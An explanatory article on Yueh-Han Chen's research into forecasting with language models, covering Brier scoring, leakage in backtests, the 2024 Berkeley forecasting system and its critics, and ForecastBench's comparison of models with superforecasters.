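# Yueh-Han Chen's research on forecasting with language models

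## Chen's career and how forecasts are judged

Chen Yueh-Han, who also publishes as Yueh-Han Chen and goes by John Chen, is a machine-learning researcher. Chen's early work concerns whether language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can accurately estimate the probabilities of future events. Chen shared first authorship of two papers on this in 2024. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that came close to the accuracy of the crowds on forecasting websites. Some months later, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that expert forecasters clearly beat the best model tested. Danny Halawi and Fred Zhang also worked with Chen on both papers. The two papers compared models with different groups of people and used different kinds of test, so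 their findings conflict less than they seem to.

Chen worked on the first paper at the University of California, Berkeley, with Jacob Steinhardt as a co-author. The questions the Berkeley team collected are public on Chen's account at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Chen's affiliation on the second paper is New York University (NYU), where Chen is a graduate student researcher, according to Chen's profile on the social network Bluesky. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, has seven entries for Chen from 2024 to 2026. Co-authors from the NYU years include He He and Brenden Lake, who has since moved to Princeton. Some of this later work is on safety evaluation. *SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025) tested whether models apply 104 established safety facts, such as the choking danger of melon balls for small children, when a user's question touches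 on one without asking about it. Over 10,428 test scenarios, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 58% of the facts. Chen also returned to prediction as a co-author of *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), on predicting which of two research ideas will work better.

### Scoring a forecast

Chen's two papers are about judgmental forecasting, in which a forecaster weighs news, background knowledge and historical precedent to arrive at a probability. Statistical forecasting instead fits a model to a long series of past values and extrapolates from it, which works well when data are plentiful and the world is not changing much. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, note that judgmental forecasting can handle questions for which past data are scarce. For example, there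 is no useful data series for estimating the chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years.

Most of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and come with rules for settling it. One in the Berkeley collection, opened on 17 April 2023, was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May. Under the rules, liftoff counted only if the rocket left the pad intact and under its own power. Anyone could submit a probability and revise it as news came in, until the question resolved "yes" on 20 April.

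It is hard to judge a probability forecast from a single outcome, since an event with a 70% chance may still not happen. Researchers therefore score forecasts over many questions, usually with the Brier score. For a forecast f between 0 and 1, and an outcome o that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is (f − o)². Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who forecasts 50% on every question always scores 0.25, so researchers use that score as the baseline for a forecaster with no information.

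Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose the real chance of an event is p. The expected score of a forecast f is then

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when f equals p and positive everywhere else. With p at 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens it to 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when, as here, only forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score. If the penalty were the gap between f and o, without the square, the best forecast for a 70% chance would be 100%.

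The leftover term, p(1 − p), is the part of the score that no amount of skill can remove. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities would average 0.25 on fair coin tosses, but under 0.05 on events that are each 95% likely. A Brier score of 0.18 therefore can't be judged good or bad without knowing how hard the questions were, and comparisons between forecasters are most informative when they all answer the same questions.

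Strictly proper scoring rules also reward honest forecasts only on average, so a competitor who wants to come first may have reason to report something else. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 answering a batch of questions about American politics in 2025, nearly all of which depend on who wins the 2024 election. A forecaster who picks a winner and answers everything accordingly will do very well half the time and terribly the other half, and so has a better chance of topping a ranking than one who reports honest uncertainty throughout.

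Calibration measures less than the Brier score does. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. If 40% of the questions in a set resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% to each is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.24. Another forecaster might split the same questions into two halves, give 80% to one half and 0% to the other, and be right about both frequencies. That forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.08, by distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration alone does not measure this ability.

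### Crowds and superforecasters

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine their users' probabilities into a single probability for each question. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade on the outcome, and the price serves as the combined probability. Both are crowd aggregates, which are usually hard to beat.

Crowd forecasts do well partly because of how averaging works. Suppose three people give an event 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of about 0.117, but their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is better. The mean forecast can never score worse than the members' average, and the gain is exactly the variance of their forecasts, so the more people disagree, the more their errors cancel. This identity does not hold exactly for the medians or weighted averages that many platforms use. It also doesn't guarantee that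 a crowd beats its best members, only its typical one. The evidence for that stronger claim is empirical. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the aggregate of all its forecasters consistently did better than aggregates of the best five, ten or thirty, chosen on their past scores.

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Karger and colleagues used the median forecast of a group of superforecasters as the expert standard in the ForecastBench paper. Their co-authors include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work the forecasting literature draws on heavily. A superforecaster panel is small and selected, unlike a platform's crowd, which is large and open to anyone. Given the Metaculus result, it is not obvious in advance which group sets the higher bar, so "human-level" means little in this field unless the comparison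 group is specified.

### Testing on the past and on the future

A language model has a knowledge cut-off, the date after which its training data is supposed to contain nothing. This lets researchers test its forecasts without waiting for events to happen. If a model's data stops in spring 2023, a researcher in early 2024 can take questions that opened in June 2023 and have since resolved, give the model only news from before a chosen date, and score its answers immediately. This is usually called backtesting or retrodiction, and Halawi and colleagues tested their system this way.

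The slower method is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. The answers cannot be in the model's training data, because nobody knows them yet. Paleka and colleagues call this method the gold standard, but it can take months or years, by which time the model may be out of date.

In a backtest, information about the outcome can leak to the model in several ways. Sometimes the model can deduce the answer just from knowing when it is being tested. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed yet. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the Berkeley dataset had resolved early in a way that gave the answer away. This flaw is too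 small to produce a near-human score by itself.

Search is a more troublesome way for later information to leak in. Systems that use retrieval (looking up relevant documents and giving them to the model before it answers) rely on a search engine to exclude anything published after the chosen date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to the months before the award. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which was announced that October. The ranking of correctly dated pages can also reveal later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, an association few people would have made before the 2021 Capitol riot.

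The cut-offs are approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 for its GPT-4o model, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cut-off was November, it gave the date of a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They could not rule out a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Karger and colleagues add that training after the main run may teach a model later facts. They also criticize fixed sets of past questions because each new generation of models makes them obsolete and companies have a financial interest in exaggerating their scores.

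Even partial leakage of an outcome into a model's training data can greatly improve its Brier score, because the score squares the forecast's error. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without leakage, but traces of the outcome in its training data raise the forecast to 70%, halfway to 100%. If the event happens, the score falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement that full memorisation would bring. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive this as a general rule and conclude that leakage does the most damage on questions where the outcome was a surprise and the training data covered it well.

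They also show that the standard check for leakage does not work. The check compares a model's scores on events before and after its cut-off and treats a drop as a sign of memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so that none of the outcomes could be in the training data. When they split these questions by date, four of the five models did significantly better, relative to the crowd, on the older half, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale. Such a drop can occur without memorisation because a model's background knowledge is more current for the weeks just after its cut-off than for later months. Both this effect and memorisation depend on the cut-off date, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate the two, however many questions are added.

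They propose checking for leakage with information from outside the test. One method is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at a known cut-off, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop at once. Another is to compare the model with one whose training data ended before the test period began. They found one case of leakage concentrated at a cut-off. In five other models that had looked suspicious, they found no significant leakage at the boundaries they tested, though they could have missed smaller effects. Backtests that include such an outside reference are still useful, but results reported without one should be trusted somewhat less, though how much less is unknown.

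Live questions also have a weakness: many come from platforms where people are already forecasting, so a model that matches the crowd's forecast may have found it and copied it. Paleka and colleagues point to a question about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad on which people had been betting and explaining their reasoning since May 2023.

### Results before 2024

In 2022 Zou and colleagues released Autocast, a collection of 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments, together with more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date. The test questions resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022. The best system, a model with 2.8 billion parameters that read the ten most relevant articles it could retrieve, answered 65.4% of true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 50% for coin-flipping and 92.4% for the human crowd (Halawi and colleagues give the crowd's figure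 as 92.8%). This measure depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so forecasts of 51% and 99% score the same. The crowd's figure also comes from its last forecast before a question closed, when the answer was often almost clear. Even so, the gap was very wide, and a later competition with a large prize pool failed to produce a system that came near the human forecasters.

In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) tested GPT-4, a far stronger model, in a live Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and drew 843 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster, consider base rates and argue both sides, and gave it the background text from Metaculus. GPT-4 made one forecast per question. Schoenegger and Park compared it with the crowd's median at the end of the same day, so that people gained nothing from later revisions.

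Over the 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 averaged a Brier score of 0.20 and the crowd averaged 0.07. The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of them. GPT-4's score was not significantly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, though with so few questions the test could easily have missed a modest amount of skill. The difference between GPT-4 and the crowd was significant despite the small sample (p = 0.003). Schoenegger and Park suggested that GPT-4 might have done well on professional exams partly by memorising answers, which it could not do for questions whose answers did not exist yet.

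Halawi and colleagues cite a second study from 2023 that also found that GPT-4 and other models forecast less accurately than human crowds. They observed that both studies had done little or nothing to improve the models' forecasting. GPT-4 could not look up news during the Metaculus tournament. The Autocast systems could, but they were built on much weaker models.

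## The 2024 system for forecasting with language models

Halawi and colleagues released their paper in February 2024 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their system gave GPT-4 recent news, a tested procedure for reasoning about it, and training on good forecasts, all of which the model had lacked in the Metaculus tournament. One test question was whether Kevin McCarthy, who had just lost his post as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would resign from the House by 30 November 2023.

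### From question to forecast

The system first uses two prompts to get search queries from GPT-4. One asks for queries directly, and the other has the model break the question into sub-questions first. For an election, the direct prompt produces searches for polls, while the sub-questions lead to searches on campaign finances, the economy and geopolitics. The team kept both prompts because their queries overlapped little.

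The queries go to two news services, Google News and NewsCatcher. For each query, each service returns up to ten articles published between the question's opening and the simulated date of the forecast. Many are irrelevant, so a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, rates their relevance from 1 to 6, and the system drops anything rated 3 or lower. To save money, GPT-3.5 sees only each article's title and first 250 words. In a check on 169 articles, this method found 73% of those that GPT-4 rated relevant from their full text. GPT-3.5 then summarizes each remaining article in at most 100 words, keeping information relevant to the question, and the 15 most relevant summaries go on to the next stage.

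In the 2024 system, base GPT-4 (the version without extra training) receives a scratchpad prompt, which makes it write out its reasoning in set steps. The model restates the question, lists reasons for "no" and then for "yes", rates the strength of each, weighs them and gives an initial probability. Then it checks whether that probability is too confident or too cautious, considers the base rate (how often such events happen) and gives a final answer. The team wrote 15 versions of this prompt and kept the three that scored best on separate validation questions.

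Base GPT-4 answers each of the three prompts once. A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned (trained further) on chosen examples answers three more times, given only the question and the summaries. In one answer on McCarthy, the fine-tuned model went through the reasoning steps without being asked to. It treated the lack of any announcement as a strong reason for "no", and treated reports that he wanted to "get the hell out" as a moderate reason for "yes". It forecast 20%, and the question resolved "no".

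The system combines the six forecasts with what the paper calls a trimmed mean. It halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and divides the other half among the remaining five, whereas an ordinary trimmed mean discards the extreme values. If five forecasts average 14% and the sixth is 50%, the plain mean is 20% and the system's answer is 17%.

Combining the forecasts helped only slightly. On the validation questions, the individual forecasts averaged a Brier score of 0.1676, while their plain mean scored 0.1656 and their trimmed mean 0.1649. The gain from a plain mean equals the variance of the forecasts, so the six typically lay within four or five percentage points of their average. They were far more alike than forecasts from a human crowd, so they had few independent errors to cancel.

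### Training on forecasts that beat the crowd

Good forecasts with written explanations are scarce, so the team had models produce training examples. They ran the system on 3,762 questions that had resolved before June 2023. For each question and simulated date, they generated 16 forecasts, using two sets of articles, four prompts and two models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. This produced 73,632 pieces of reasoning, and they kept the 13,253 whose forecasts had a better Brier score than the crowd's and were within 0.15 of the crowd's probability. Their budget limited them to training GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent.

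The limit of 0.15 counteracts a bias in the selection. Suppose the crowd gives an event 60% and it happens. Every forecast above 60% beats the crowd, and a forecast of 99% beats it by more than a forecast of 70% does. If the team had trained the model on every forecast that beat the crowd, the data would have included extreme forecasts that proved right but not equally extreme ones that proved wrong, which would have taught the model to be overconfident. In this example, the limit excludes forecasts above 75%.

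For the same reason, the team averaged each surviving forecast with the crowd's before using it as a training target, so 74% became 67%. Together the two rules keep every target within 7.5 percentage points of the crowd. Halawi and colleagues warn that training on outcomes, which would mean targets of 0% or 100%, can damage calibration.

The paper describes this training as self-supervised, but the method needs a competent human crowd to learn from. Although the system does not receive the crowd's forecast when it answers a new question, its training targets closely followed crowd forecasts.

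### The test and its results

The test set contained 914 yes-or-no questions that opened on or after 1 June 2023. They came from Polymarket (300), Manifold (297), Metaculus (275), Good Judgment Open (38) and INFER (4). The team had already removed questions that were ill-defined or overly personal, or that had attracted few forecasts or little trading.

The system forecast each question at up to five simulated dates. If a question is open for T days, forecast number k falls on day

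(T − 1)^(k/5), for k = 1 to 5.

For a 33-day window, the formula becomes 32^(k/5), or 2^k, which gives days 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The dates cluster near the start because questions tend to be most active soon after opening. The system skips any date after the question has resolved, which leaves 86% of the dates.

The formula uses the planned closing date because using the resolution date would have leaked information about the answer. A question such as whether a rocket will launch by 1 May resolves early only if the launch happens, so closely spaced dates would be a sign that the answer is "yes". Spreading the dates between opening and resolution would, however, have given every question five forecasts.

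The main results are below. The base-rate forecaster knows only how often each platform's questions resolve "yes".

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Base rate of each platform | 0.22 |
| Best model without help (GPT-4) | 0.208 |
| System without news or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| System without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Crowd and system combined | 0.146 |

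The system closed about half of the gap between unaided GPT-4 and the crowd (0.029 of 0.059). Most of the 14 models that the team tested without help scored around 0.25 or worse, and even GPT-4 was only slightly better than the base-rate forecaster.

Adding news improved the score the most, by 0.020, compared with 0.007 for fine-tuning and about 0.002 for better prompts. When the team used only fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5 scored 0.183 and GPT-4 scored 0.182. Halawi and colleagues take this as evidence that the results do not depend on GPT-4's power. However, GPT-3.5 had learned from reasoning that GPT-4 and Claude wrote, so the stronger models still contributed to its score.

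The system's accuracy, meaning the share of its forecasts on the correct side of 50%, was 71.5%, compared with 77.0% for the crowd. Answering "no" every time would have been right on about 62% of the questions. The gap of 5.5 percentage points is far smaller than the gap on Autocast in 2022, mainly because the crowd was less accurate on these questions. The Berkeley team attribute the crowd's lower accuracy to harder questions. They also scored the crowd's early forecasts on each question, not only its last one.

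### How near to human accuracy

In the paper's conclusion, Halawi and colleagues call theirs the first machine-learning system to forecast "at near human levels". FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, published the most detailed criticism of this claim in September 2024, in *Contra Papers Claiming Superhuman AI Forecasting*, and declared a conflict of interest. Its staff reviewed four papers and considered this one by far the best, but found its title and conclusions misleading. Halawi and colleagues had described a difference of 0.02 in Brier score as a large margin when models beat the 50% baseline. The system's score was 0.03 worse than the crowd's, which is also a large margin by that standard.

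The criticism is fair as a comparison with the crowd, since the system's deficit is about ten times the standard error that the team reported for either score. Among the main platforms, the gap was smallest on Manifold (0.219 for the system and 0.200 for the crowd), and FutureSearch notes that Manifold's crowd did noticeably worse than Metaculus's in a 2023 comparison on shared questions. But most people forecast less accurately than a crowd, and the team did not compare the system with individuals. FutureSearch itself was fairly confident that AI systems in 2024 could beat average or even experienced human forecasters, though probably not the top 2% on Metaculus.

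The system was also far from reproducing the crowd's forecasts, despite their similar average scores. The combined forecast in the table gives the crowd four times the system's weight. For it to score 0.146, the two must have differed by roughly 24 percentage points on a typical forecast (the root-mean-square difference). Because of this disagreement, mixing in the clearly weaker system improved on the crowd's score, though only by 0.003.

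The system trailed the crowd most when the crowd was rightly confident. By 30 November the crowd's probability that McCarthy would resign had dropped to 1%, while the fine-tuned model's was 20%. The model's forecast had a Brier score of 0.04, and the crowd's had a score of 0.0001. Halawi and colleagues suggest that models hedge because companies train them for safety.

The team's calibration results suggest another explanation. If the model had only softened its conclusions, events that it gave 20% would have happened much less often than that, and a standard statistical correction would have improved its scores. The team tried such corrections and found no improvement, because the system was already well calibrated apart from slight underconfidence near 0% and 100%. It seems instead to have been worse at telling near-certain cases from likely ones. The summaries for the McCarthy question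 included articles from 30 November reporting that he had announced nothing. A person would have noticed that the deadline was hours away, but the model never mentioned this in its written reasoning. One example cannot establish the cause, but better reasoning about time would fix this error, while making every forecast more extreme would not.

The claim that the system sometimes beat the crowd is weaker. On the validation questions, the team found that the system did relatively well when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, at the first three dates, and when the search returned at least five relevant articles. They then looked at only the test forecasts that met all three conditions, which were 22% of the total. On these, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247.

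Halawi and colleagues call this margin of 0.007 significant because it is more than 1.5 standard errors. The usual threshold is about two standard errors of the difference between the scores. The standard errors are 0.005 for the system's score and 0.004 for the crowd's, and the team acknowledge that these are probably too small. Both scores are also close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Checking whether the conditions are met requires the crowd's forecast, so the system could not use this rule without people.

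The advantage also shrank on new questions. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system beat it by 0.047 on the validation set but by 0.002 on the test set. The team had used the validation questions to tune the system and to look for its strengths, so some of the apparent advantage was probably chance.

Halawi and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that the system "in some settings surpasses" the crowd. They narrowed this to "a certain relaxed setting" for the NeurIPS listing but kept the broader wording in the version printed in the proceedings.

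### Reception and a rival test

The broad version of the claim spread the most. In March 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen posted Halawi and colleagues' abstract on the blog Marginal Revolution, adding only a one-line joke. In comments quoted by FutureSearch, one reader was not surprised that language models "can match us", and another called the human success rate a low bar. The paper's results support neither remark, since the system did not match the crowd and the crowd is a high bar.

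*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, another paper from early 2024, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, reported a similar success from a live test. The median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions showed no statistically significant difference from the human crowd's. A live test keeps outcomes from leaking to the models, but nine of the 12 had no access to news, and the sample was very small. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that even over 50 questions, a forecaster with substantial random error would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

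Schoenegger and colleagues also tested for equivalence, treating two groups as equally good if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so, as FutureSearch points out, someone who always answers 50% would count as the crowd's equal with a score of 0.25. Halawi and colleagues' test on 914 questions could detect much smaller differences, though it had to use past questions to do so. Its evidence that news improves forecasts is more informative than the live test's failure to find a gap.

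### Leakage in the test on past questions

The GPT-4 version behind the base forecasts had a knowledge cut-off of April 2023. To check this, Halawi and colleagues asked the models about 20 major events from the following summer, and the models either denied knowledge or made something up. GPT-4 correctly answered all 20 questions about events from the winter before its cut-off. These results support the stated cut-off, but direct questions can miss traces of later knowledge, as GPT-4o's answer about the Biden–Xi meeting suggests. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months between the cut-off and the first test question, and the Berkeley test left about one month.

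Leakage through the news search would matter more, since news accounted for most of the system's improvement. The system used links in a question's background text only if they led to approved news sites, and it checked their publication dates. The paper describes only a date limit, applied through the news services, for the system's main searches. Paleka and colleagues found such limits unreliable in general search engines, but it is unknown how often the two news services leaked later information. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching only reliably dated sources and ranking them with simple word matching, or with older models that contain no later knowledge.

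The system did relatively well early on, when the crowd was unsure, and when the search found many articles. Either hedging or leaked articles could explain this pattern. Hedging hurts a forecast's score least when the outcome is uncertain, and leaked articles would help most before the crowd had the same information.

The few questions whose early resolution revealed their answers are a smaller concern, especially since the prompts present the simulated date as today's date, so the model has no direct sign that it is answering in hindsight. Paleka and colleagues concede that they have no proof that any of these flaws inflated the published scores, but they argue that a test with so many possible shortcuts is hard to trust.

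Halawi made a similar case against another team's system. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) announced a bot from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, in September 2024. The bot searched for news and had GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, weigh reasons for and against. On 177 past Metaculus questions, it reached 87.7% accuracy, against 87.0% for the crowd. Halawi ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. According to comments on the announcement's forum version, *AI Forecasting Bots Incoming*, the bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, a much wider gap than the Berkeley system's.

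Halawi blamed the assumption that GPT-4o's knowledge ended in October 2023. The model could name Mike Johnson as McCarthy's successor as Speaker, and Johnson's election late that month was the subject of one of the 177 questions. A commenter also found a problem with the search. A Google search for an Israeli attack on Iran, limited to dates before October 2023, returned an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that the bot beat the crowd only after its probabilities, but not the crowd's, were statistically rescaled.

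Halawi's re-test was informal, and he had worked on a competing system. The re-test used different questions, so it does not show how much of the original result was due to leakage. Still, the bot's claimed equality with the crowd did not hold on newer questions, and no comparable re-test of the Berkeley system is available to rule out the same problem.

Rerunning the Berkeley test with newer models would not properly measure their forecasting ability, because its questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, before those models' cut-offs. Karger and colleagues say they built ForecastBench for this reason, using only questions about events that have not happened yet.

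## ForecastBench and its first comparison with superforecasters

Chen shared first authorship of the ForecastBench paper with Ezra Karger and Houtan Bastani of the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting. The team released the paper in September 2024 and presented it in April 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The institute runs the benchmark, and a grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy covers it until at least mid-2027.

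The paper's appendix gives an example of why fixed sets of past questions become unreliable for testing newer models. Karger and colleagues ran newer models on the Berkeley questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no news and no fine-tuning, scored 0.178, about the same as the full Berkeley system's 0.179. The model may have been better at forecasting, or it may have remembered some of the answers, and there is no way to tell which from the score.

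### One round of questions

Every night, software collects questions from nine sources and discards badly framed or already resolved ones. Four of the sources are the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and the team calls their questions market questions. One from Metaculus is whether the Cavendish, the banana that most of the western world eats, will make up less than half of world banana exports in any year before 2035. A fungus is spreading through Cavendish plantations, and in July 2024 the Metaculus crowd put the chance of such a drop in export share at 48%.

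The other five sources are ACLED (conflicts and protests), FRED (economic data), DBnomics (official statistics), Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance. Software uses templates to turn their data into dataset questions. One asked whether the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on a later date than on 21 July 2024, the deadline for forecasts. Each dataset question has eight later dates, from seven days to ten years ahead, and some can be much easier to forecast than others. The answer for Abbeville is almost certainly "no" for January 2025 but close to a coin toss for July 2025.

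In the original design, the institute released 1,000 questions every two weeks. Half were single questions, with 250 of each type, and half were combination questions, which pair two questions from the same source. For each pair, a model had to give the probability that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would. A dataset pair therefore needed four forecasts for each of eight dates, or 32 in all. Karger and colleagues put the total for a round at 250 × (1 + 4 + 8 + 32) = 11,250 forecasts. Developers had 24 hours to submit them, which made it impractical to have people make the forecasts. The team filled in missing forecasts with 50% on dataset questions and the crowd's current forecast on market questions.

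Some market questions stay open for years, so until a question resolved, the team scored each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the day before. If the crowd still gives the Cavendish question 48%, a model that also forecasts 48% gets a perfect score of 0, although its expected score against the real outcome is about 0.25.

The provisional score measures agreement with the crowd, which is only a substitute for accuracy. If the crowd's probability is correct, the provisional score leaves out only the part of the Brier score that no skill can remove. This makes it lower on average than the final score, but by the same amount for every forecaster, so the ranking is still fair. If the crowd is wrong, then until the question resolves, a forecaster who knows better gets a worse score for disagreeing.

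### The people and the models

For the human comparison, the team drew 200 single questions from the July 2024 round, split roughly evenly between the two types. They recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person answered 20 questions in an hour-long survey, so each question received about 49 forecasts. Three quarters of the participants were under 35, and 31% lived in South Africa, more than in any other country.

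The 39 superforecasters had nine days and received at least $1,000 each. Each first answered 20 questions alone. From about halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss them, and answer more questions. Questions received eight forecasts on average, but some received only three. In July 2026, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* described these superforecasters as "working largely alone", which seems to conflict with the group stage. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and was disputing later results from the benchmark.

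The team scored only the median forecast of each group. They also tested 17 models without fine-tuning. Some runs used a zero-shot prompt, which asks only for a probability. Others used the Berkeley scratchpad prompt, with or without articles from the Berkeley news search.

In some runs the prompt also included freeze values, which the team recorded when they drew up the questions, ten days before the deadline. For a market question, the freeze value is the crowd's forecast, such as the 48% for the Cavendish. For a dataset question, it is the latest figure, such as 17.95°C at Abbeville. The human forecasters had this information too. In *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) found crowd forecasts attached to all the market questions in the human set, and superforecasters mentioned them in their written reasoning.

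### The 2024 results

The table shows scores on the human question set, for dates up to 180 days ahead. The overall score is the average of the other two columns, so the 76 market forecasts together count as much as the 422 dataset forecasts.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
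| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with freeze values | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with freeze values and news | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without either | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with news only | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.139 |
| 50% on dataset questions, crowd forecast on market questions | 0.250 | 0.073 | 0.162 |

The superforecasters were more accurate than both the public and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with freeze values (p < 0.001 for each). Claude was more accurate than the superforecasters on 31% of the questions. It nearly tied with the public overall, but did better than the public on dataset questions and worse on market questions.

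The 95% confidence intervals for the superforecasters (0.076 to 0.116) and Claude (0.099 to 0.146) overlap. The difference can still be significant because forecasters tend to do badly on the same questions, and comparing them question by question removes that shared variation. But the test assumes that questions are independent, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this could overstate their confidence. All the 90-day forecasts, for example, were about the same day in October 2024, so a single rise in share prices could have decided many of them. Claude beat the superforecasters at that horizon, scoring 0.151 to their 0.172, and lost at the other three.

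Results also varied by topic. Claude scored 0.224 on economics and business, not much better than always answering 50%, while the superforecasters scored 0.134. Claude did slightly better than the superforecasters on environment and energy (0.126 against 0.141), a category that includes weather questions like the one about Abbeville.

Freeze values improved Claude's score only on market questions, and by less than they could have. Claude scored 0.107, while copying the crowd's forecast on the deadline would have scored 0.073. The freeze values were ten days out of date, but Dominus found that this delay worsened the crowd's score by only 0.008 over 3,175 later questions, so Claude's own adjustments probably caused most of the gap.

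Dominus calculates that superforecasters beat the crowd on the 57 market questions in the human set that had resolved by August 2026, scoring 0.083 to the crowd's 0.100. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the superforecasters' advantage runs from 0.002 to 0.035, but it is better evidence than the provisional scores in the table. There, superforecasters scored 0.074 and copying the crowd scored 0.073, which seems to show that superforecasters added nothing to the crowd's forecasts. However, provisional scoring favours copying, and at least a quarter of the paper's 76 market scores were probably provisional, since only 57 of the questions had resolved by August 2026.

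### Combination questions

When two events have little to do with each other, multiplying their probabilities is enough to estimate the chance that both happen. Karger and colleagues give the example of the S&P 500 share index reaching a record high and Spain winning the next men's World Cup. A record high and an American recession are linked, so a good forecast has to account for that.

When the team added combination questions to the human set, the superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096, and the best model, GPT-4o with freeze values, 0.130. Combination questions need a different baseline, because giving 25% to each of the four outcomes scores 0.1875. The paper's averages imply that GPT-4o scored about 0.18 on the dataset pairs, hardly better than an uninformed guess.

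However, the human participants were not asked about these pairs, so the team multiplied their forecasts for the single questions as if the events were independent. Karger and colleagues point out that this puts people at a disadvantage because it ignores links between events. It also helps them, because the multiplied probabilities always add up to 100%, whereas a model had to produce as many as 32 consistent numbers for one question. Some of the models' errors may have come from failing to keep these numbers consistent. Multiplying each model's own single forecasts in the same way would make the comparison fairer.

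### Why news did not help

In the Berkeley test, news had improved base GPT-4's score by 0.020. On ForecastBench's full set of 1,000 questions, the same news search worsened the score of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of that model, from 0.143 to 0.163. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score worsened by 0.010 and GPT-4o's by 0.002. The ForecastBench paper reports that news did not help but does not explain why.

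The type of question is probably part of the reason. News articles rarely cover the temperature at Abbeville. GPT-4 Turbo's entire decline in accuracy came from dataset questions, where its score worsened from 0.172 to 0.211. Irrelevant articles may have skewed its forecasts. The Berkeley team had also tuned their search on questions from forecasting platforms, whose topics are more likely to be in the news.

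This doesn't explain why GPT-4 Turbo's score on market questions barely changed (0.115 without news and 0.114 with it). One possibility is that many of these questions were too far from resolving for current news to matter much. The Berkeley questions took 42 days to resolve on average, and the system made some of its forecasts shortly before the outcome. Another possibility is that leakage through the search made news look more useful in the Berkeley test than it was. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

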